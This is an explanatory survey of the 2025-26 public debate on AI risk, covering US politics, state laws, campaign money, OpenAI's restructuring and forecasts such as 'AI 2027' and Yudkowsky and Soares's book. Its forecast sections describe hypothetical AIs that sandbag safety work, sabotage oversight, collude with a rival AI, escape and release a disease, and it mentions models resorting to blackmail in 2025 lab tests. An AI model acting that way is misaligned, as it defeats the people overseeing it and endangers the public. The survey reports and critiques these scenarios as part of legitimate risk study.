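# AI risk in the press and public debate, 2025

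## The political setting: the race with China, state laws and campaign money

Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers harms that people already report, such as fraud and biased decisions, and others that nobody has yet seen. The gravest is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The idea reached mainstream politics in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although their companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety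 test results. On November 1, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and a second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. By then a backlash had begun. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down.

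By 2025 the people debating AI risk fell roughly into four camps. Safety advocates, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, think companies may soon build systems they cannot control, and want binding tests, limits or a halt. Critics of present harms, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, say talk of extinction makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are and distracts from surveillance, discrimination and the treatment of workers. Accelerationists, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, see delay as the greater danger and often call safety advocates "doomers". Sceptics doubt that the technology is nearly as powerful, or will spread nearly as fast, as safety advocates and accelerationists assume. Many people don't fit neatly into one camp. For example, the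 psychologist Gary Marcus is scornful of what language models can do but wants them strictly regulated, and Anthropic's leaders warn of catastrophe while building frontier models.

### From safety to competition

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". On January 21 he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a private venture that planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, said the partners did not have the money.

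Competition with China became the main subject the same week because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem in writing before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on tests of mathematics and coding, and anyone could download it. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in American history. Many reports attributed the fall to a training cost of under $6 million, but that figure came from DeepSeek's paper on an earlier model, V3, and covered only the final training run, not earlier research and failed experiments. Investors were reacting to the possibility that AI would need fewer chips, which could reduce Nvidia's sales, while politicians treated the fall as a measure of China's position in the AI race. Trump called it a wake-up call.

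Two weeks later governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series, which France had renamed the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told them he had not come to talk about AI safety: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). His most widely repeated line was that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Spectator put it in the opening sentence of *Read*, a transcript of the speech. He got less attention for saying that his position did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", a remark quoted by The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet. Business groups and free-market advocates welcomed the change of subject. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, contrasted Paris with the British and South Korean summits and called the speech "a much-needed paradigm shift".

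About 60 signatories, including China, endorsed the summit's closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance objected to regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Safety advocates also objected, because the declaration barely addressed the dangers that the Bletchley meeting had been about. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name. Both bodies kept testing frontier models, so the new names reflected which words governments thought they could defend more than any change in the testers' work.

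### The race argument

Advocates of speed argued that advanced AI will decide military and economic power and that China is close behind. Since rules that slow American companies do not slow Chinese ones, they argued, caution in the United States hands the lead to an authoritarian state. OpenAI made a version of this argument in a March 2025 letter to the White House, saying that DeepSeek showed the American lead to be narrow and shrinking, and asking for relief from state AI laws. The scenario "AI 2027" and the paper "Superintelligence Strategy", both widely read that spring, also centred on rivalry with China but drew far more alarming conclusions from it.

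The counterargument is that a race makes accidents more likely, because each side has a reason to skip precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had shown this with a simple mathematical model in "Racing to the Precipice" more than a decade earlier. Each team picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Enmity, *e*, also runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not mind a rival winning safely, and at 1 it minds that as much as a disaster. Suppose one of two teams leads by a known margin, *d*. The follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *d*, and it gains by doing so whenever *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore cannot keep its safety above *d*/*e* without giving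 the follower a reason to cut corners. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety can be at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The model does not estimate either number for the United States and China, and it assumes that safety work always slows development. But it clarifies the disagreement, because a longer lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety. Amodei argued along these lines in January 2025 for tighter limits on chip exports to China. He said that DeepSeek had matched American models that were some months old, and that denying it chips would preserve a lead that democracies could use. Sacks and Vance wanted the lead too, but proposed to use it to go faster. The race argument is weakest against mild rules. Beijing already made companies register public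 chatbots and submit them to review, and whether an American law would shrink the lead depends on what the law requires.

### The fight over preemption

With no federal statute on frontier models, regulation fell to the states, and the industry's main legislative aim in 2025 was preemption, a federal rule that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate text released on June 5 tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named Microsoft and Meta among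 the companies for which it was the top priority.

Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines and included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republican senators who broke with their party were worried about deepfake videos, job losses and states' rights. The risk of extinction hardly came up. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove it. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1. The margin overstates the hostility to preemption, because senators who had backed the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

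Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Most of it concerned faster adoption, data centres and exports of American technology. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds. Like the moratorium, this used federal funding to discourage state rules, but it didn't require a vote. The plan also included measures that safety advocates might have proposed, though these got less attention. They covered research into how models work internally, testing frontier models for national security risks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

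California followed on September 29, 2025, when Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53. The law applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning chiefly events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law does not let the state stop a model's release.

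The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause and signed a law much closer to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, eight days after Trump had tried to stop state laws of this kind. Congress had already refused a moratorium on them for a second time when negotiators kept it out of the annual defence bill, according to Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). Trump's order of December 11 told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" ones and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit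 State-Level AI Regulation*, to set conditions under which states could keep broadband money. The order named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, though JD Supra's *March 2026* listed California's SB 53 and RAISE among the possible targets. Trump also wanted Congress to pass a federal bill, which he promised would spare state laws on child safety. Such laws had become hard to oppose after reports of teenagers' deaths following long conversations with chatbots.

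Trump's executive order on state AI laws instructs federal agencies, and the state laws stay enforceable until a legislature repeals them, Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Headlines nonetheless said that Trump had blocked the laws, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized major outlets for failing "a basic civics test". The order's practical force lay in the threat of lawsuits and lost grants, which had a considerable effect in Colorado. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, Musk's company xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on April 24. Colorado had already repealed its law by July, when *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a further federal proposal aimed at it.

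The frontier-model laws fared better. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York has opened registration for the companies the law covers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). In June 2026, six months after the warning, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

In 2026, members of Congress began to pair preemption of state AI laws with federal rules, which the 2025 moratorium had not done. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House offered a draft federal framework that would preempt state laws for three years, though a safety group still found it too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that by September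 Senate negotiators were working on a text that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A power to block releases goes further than anything in SB 53 or RAISE, and it would have been hard to imagine in Washington when Vance gave his Paris speech.

### Regulatory capture and the super PACs

In October 2025 Sacks attacked Anthropic for endorsing SB 53 and opposing the moratorium. After Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build, Sacks wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture here means shaping the rules to burden rivals. Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a federal standard, agreed with the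 administration on much of its AI policy, and had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies from its main duties.

The text of the law supports Amodei here. Its $500 million threshold exempts nearly every start-up, and the companies above it are Anthropic's largest competitors. A narrower form of the charge still holds, because Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so a duty to publish one created almost no work for it but some for less prepared rivals. Neither point settles whether the fear was sincere. Clark and Amodei had voiced such worries for years before any of these bills, but sincere worries can also benefit their business.

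Sacks's side had meanwhile organised its own campaign money. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network started with $100 million and aimed to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those who would hold the industry back. According to Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter and spending tracker, its organisers copied the cryptocurrency industry's network, Fairshake, and the two shared a strategist. A rival network, Public First, formed some months later to support stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to Public First, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines"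 (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections, though Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

Leading the Future's advertisements seldom argued about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that praised the Texas congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and came closest to discussing AI when it mentioned technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won his primary. The network's largest fight was against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, and a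 commentator quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

The network then grew cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Sataua put the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put the AI money in the race at nearly $4.1 million. Republicans the network backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said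 in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

This should not be counted as a win for the safety side, because Democrats took control of Congress that night and most Republicans backed by AI money lost, whichever network it came from. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat whom Leading the Future supported beat a Republican on whom Public First had spent $857,426, while in Colorado's 8th, Public First was on the winning side. A high overall win rate would mean just as little. White argued in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that super PACs of this kind pad their records by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The results do weaken the threat behind the Fairshake model, that legislators who regulate the industry will lose their next election. Doug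 Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, denounced super PAC money in his state Senate race and won.

### Trust in the companies

A more basic dispute than the one over motives was whether the companies would keep their own promises, and it centred on OpenAI. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. Musk was already suing OpenAI. In April 2025 a group of former employees, law professors and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the charity, to stop the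 plan. They argued that donors and staff had joined an organisation legally bound to put its mission above profit, and that no sum paid to the nonprofit could make up for the loss of its control. OpenAI answered that it could not raise the capital its mission required under the old structure. On May 5, after talks with both attorneys general, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

Two books on the company came out on the same day later that month. "The Optimist", by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, is a biography of Altman written with his cooperation. Its main contribution is a detailed account of why OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. In her account, board members learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and found that he had misinformed them about which product changes had passed an internal safety review. Two senior executives,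 Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, supplied evidence of what they saw as a pattern of dishonesty. The press had often explained the dismissal as a clash between doomers and accelerationists. Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

Karen Hao's "Empire of AI", written without OpenAI's cooperation, compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires that take data, labour and land from others and justify it by a civilising mission. Hao reported on Kenyan workers who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI at low pay, and on Chilean activists who fought a data centre over its water use. She argues that fear of dangerous AI and hope for benevolent AI both gave OpenAI a reason why it had to build the technology first. In late 2025 the blogger Andy Masley showed that the book's comparison of the Chilean data centre's water use with a town's was wrong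 by a factor of about a thousand, and Hao acknowledged the mistake. The error weakens the book's argument about water but does not affect its reporting on labour.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and holds about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The attorneys general secured a term missing from the original plan that lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt the release of a model. Critics objected that almost the same people sat on both boards. Hagey's history gives the objection some weight, because the 2023 board had full legal power to remove the chief executive but could not make its decision last a week.

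## Forecasts and arguments about superintelligence

The most widely read AI forecast of 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), was published in April. It describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The outcome depends on whether a small committee decides to overrule an AI company's leaders, a problem like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted it to handle such systems responsibly. In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that correctly predicted sweeping American limits on chip exports and models that reason in writing. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft of *AI 2027* as a story, and in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) he presented it as the sequel to the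 2021 scenario.

### AI 2027

In the story, AI automates coding and then the rest of AI research, until progress is too fast for the people supervising it to keep up. By early 2026, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is using AI to make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. In March 2027, its model Agent-3 can do the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because experiments still need scarce computing power. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research as a whole and the company is making a year's algorithmic progress every week, with superintelligence following in December.

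Oversight fails along the way. Agent-3 no longer reasons in English but in long lists of numbers that the staff cannot read. Its training is meant to reward good results and honest answers, but outside a narrow range of checkable tasks it also rewards answers that only look honest. The system becomes misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Agent-4 quietly sabotages research that might expose it. It does better on some safety tasks when random noise disrupts its thinking, which suggests it had been trying to do them badly. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

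A committee of company and government officials then votes 6 to 4 on whether to continue or slow down, and *AI 2027* has an ending for each result. If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor gains the government's trust by giving excellent advice. It later makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the system they create together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in outside researchers. Humans keep control, but only a very small group of them holds it.

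The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Enough readers missed the distinction that the authors added a note about it in November 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives critics something specific to check.

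Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, and Vice President Vance said he had read it. In the New York Times piece *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked Kokotajlo how fast the AI revolution was really happening.

The most thorough criticism of the forecast was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Part of the forecast rests on time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 80% of the time. The forecast starts at 15 minutes and gives about 40% probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times never add up to more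 than 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years. As titotal pointed out, this happens even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond.

The authors used the curve only up to the point where AI matches the best coders, so the fact that it reaches infinity does not in itself invalidate the forecast. The more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on the 10% figure, for which they gave little evidence and, at first, no uncertainty range. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the data, with predictions for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. Still, the authors paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, and in July 2025 a revised model pushed their median back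 by a year and a half. They still considered 2027 a serious possibility, which titotal's criticism does not rule out.

Gary Marcus attacked the whole story in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He gave each of eight necessary steps a 5% chance, which he called generous, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. That result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, since at 50% per step it would be 1 in 256. The steps are also not independent, because an AI that had automated coding would make automated research more likely. And the result is the chance of this exact story, when many others could end just as badly. Marcus made a stronger objection when he complained that the scenario introduces each new Agent with little explanation of how anyone would build it. He also thought the scenario would speed up the race it warned about, by helping companies raise money and frightening hawks in Washington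 and Beijing.

### How the forecast has held up

AI Futures Project, the authors' think tank, has graded the forecast twice. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in published software. The authors had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5% by then and 81% by the end of the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had forecast.

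Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a graph they had published, which turned out to contain an error. The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, on which all the later steps in the forecast depend. By the forecasters' own figures, this speed-up had advanced at only about 17% of the forecast pace, partly because they now thought they had overestimated it at the start. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

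By August 2026 the authors put overall progress at 70 to 90% of the forecast pace. The figure had risen partly because they no longer counted the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench, but AI had also become much more useful to the people building it. In an Anthropic survey that April, the average staff estimate was that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, although people tend to overestimate such gains. At 75% of the forecast pace, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story. Some political predictions were less accurate. China had not merged its AI companies into one national project, and the authors' largest error was about how important the public would consider AI.

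Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 would give only limited support to the scenario's later predictions. The early part of the scenario extends existing trends, while the later part depends on a feedback loop in research and on an AI that schemes against its makers. The authors said their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026.

### AI as a normal technology

Prospect contrasted Kokotajlo with two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose work it called important but "much less hyped". The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, twelve days after "AI 2027" appeared. They used "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will change the economy over decades. They did not mean that AI is minor, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

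Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished inventing AI methods from making useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations take up the products and change how they work. Different limits slow each stage. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Hospitals and courts have similar reasons to adopt AI slowly, and more reason where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They thought drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

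*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply from the "AI 2027" side, argued that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting systems will overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Both sides agree that hospitals are slow to adopt software, but they disagree over whether an AI much better than any human at research, persuasion and management would face the same delays.

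In November 2025 both groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and that it might still fail at routine tasks at the end of the decade. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, so AI should not run critical systems on its own. Both wanted transparency from developers, independent audits and governments able to detect if a company secretly started a loop of AI self-improvement. People can support these measures without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

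A year later Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and restated the position. They charted people by whether they take AI's power seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. They argued that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics do only the first, while people who mainly want to protect existing professions and institutions do only the second. The three placed themselves in the group that does both. In medicine, for example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery and that clinical trials will then delay the drugs, and they want to ask how trials could safely become faster.

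Their tone had changed since 2025. They now called AI "transformative", expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly and took self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They still held their central claim that human and organisational change sets the pace. They also saw a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This result bears directly on the second step of "AI 2027", although one trial is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

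OpenAI's $20 billion in revenue is some evidence against slow adoption, but it is less than 0.1% of American output. Later that month, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguished where AI is heading from its speed and scale. By late 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly disputing the speed and scale.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a book arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, every human will die. They give no date for this. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

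Yudkowsky and Soares begin by claiming that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. A model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts slightly, over and over, so that the model's outputs score better. Engineers understand this procedure but not why the finished numbers produce a particular answer. Few experts dispute this, and OpenAI has compared the process to training a dog. One objection is that people can control things they don't fully understand. Farmers bred reliable animals without knowing any genetics, and developers can test a model, retrain it and increasingly read parts of its internal workings. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests show only how a model behaves when tested, and that tools for reading models lag far behind the models.

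The next premise is that training produces goals nobody intended. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sweetness and later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. They argue that a model trained to be helpful will similarly come to want things that went along with helpfulness in training, and that a more powerful model could get those things in ways that leave no room for people.

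The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk from AI seriously, objected that evolution had no foresight, whereas developers choose the training data, watch the results and correct them. He also argued that imperfect goals would not necessarily lead an AI to try to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers correct the behaviour they can see, and that small differences in goals matter more as a system gains options. Unwanted behaviour does occur. Chatbots flatter users although their makers try to prevent it, and in laboratory tests in 2025 some models resorted to blackmail. But these cases do not show that a trained system would end up indifferent to human life, as the premise requires.

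Their third premise is that a superintelligence with such goals would defeat us. They compare this to chess, where a beginner playing a strong program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They illustrate the premise with a story about an AI that escapes, earns money, recruits people who don't know whom they are working for, and releases a disease. The conclusion is hard to resist once one grants a system that is better than humans at everything, including strategy, so critics tend to question how such a system would come about. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk*, argued that its case depends on a sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. If progress is gradual, people can learn from smaller failures and use weaker AI systems to watch stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even with gradual progress, some AI will be the first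 that is able to overpower humanity, and safety methods tested on weaker systems will have to work on that one on the first try.

They conclude from this that development must stop everywhere. They propose a treaty that would bar anyone from holding more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If all else failed, governments would enforce it by bombing a data centre. The obvious objections are that governments would not agree to it, and that policing computers on this scale would give them dangerous powers and delay new medicines. In defence of the treaty, they point to nuclear arms control and to the small number of companies able to make the most advanced chips, which would make monitoring easier. Someone less certain than they are, who put the chance of extinction at one in ten, could still want a halt, but would have to take the treaty's drawbacks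 far more seriously than they do.

Reviewers disagreed about the book's style and argument. David Shariatmadari in the *Guardian* found it clear and hard to dismiss. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, and Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* thought the argument fatally flawed. Adam Becker argued in the *Atlantic* that such doom-mongering helps the AI companies, much as Marcus had said of "AI 2027". The more useful disagreement was among people who already feared AI. MacAskill and Collier accepted that superintelligence could be catastrophic but rejected the claim that catastrophe was nearly certain, and many in AI safety shared their view.

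"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither would race for dominance. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They argued that a nuclear attack is visible to everyone, whereas a government might not know that a rival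 was near superintelligence and might strike too early or too late. Sabotage might also only delay a project that has copies of its work elsewhere, and an attack on the soil of a nuclear power could start the war it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks has answered that rivals already have the means and the motive for sabotage, so agreeing on limits would make the situation safer. That is a reasonable case for talks between governments, but it implies that deterrence would not be stable without them.

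### Company promises, the plateau and the bubble

The companies talked about superintelligence as a product. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was aiming at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and in June he wrote that the takeoff had started. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hired Wang to run a new superintelligence laboratory after paying about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI. On July 30 he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and promised everyone a personal one, meaning something closer to a very capable assistant than to Agent-5. O'Sullivan (2025) argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Such talk helps attract money and staff, but that alone does not make it false.

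On August 7 OpenAI released GPT-5, which Altman compared to having a PhD-level expert in any subject on call. The presentation included charts with bars of the wrong height. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between fast and slow versions of the model made it seem less intelligent than it was, and users found basic mistakes in its answers. Many also missed the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn but soon restored for paying customers. Marcus called the new model overhyped, and in the *New Yorker* Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this.

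The claim that language models had plateaued rested largely on comparing GPT-5 with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released several stronger models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw only the last part of the improvement. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, in line with the existing trend. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had moved towards their view after GPT-5's disappointing release may have misunderstood it, since it concerns how AI spreads and would still hold if models became much better.

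The plateau in AI progress that people announced in August 2025 did not happen. In November 2026 METR reported, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, so the results do not establish how well AI handles open-ended work.

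The bubble claim is about prices and profits, so it needs different evidence. A week after the GPT-5 launch, Altman said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Days later, technology shares fell as the press spread a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that 95% of organisations had got no return from generative AI. The report drew on a few dozen interviews, a small survey and published accounts of company projects, and it defined success narrowly, so the figure was weaker evidence than headlines implied. The spending commitments were a better reason for concern. By November 2025, OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, roughly 70 times its annualised revenue. Some of the money came from chipmakers that would get it back as orders.

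Whether those investments make money depends on more than whether models improve. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost money, although the railways worked and carried more passengers every year. AI investors could lose money in the same way if competition holds prices down while expensive chips go out of date. They could also profit even if models stopped improving, as long as enough businesses found uses for the existing ones.

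## Laboratory tests, incidents and reports of harm to users

"AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both depend on AI systems acting against the people who run them. The best-known evidence for this in 2025 came from tests in which researchers put a model in an invented situation, gave it tools such as email and recorded what it did.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

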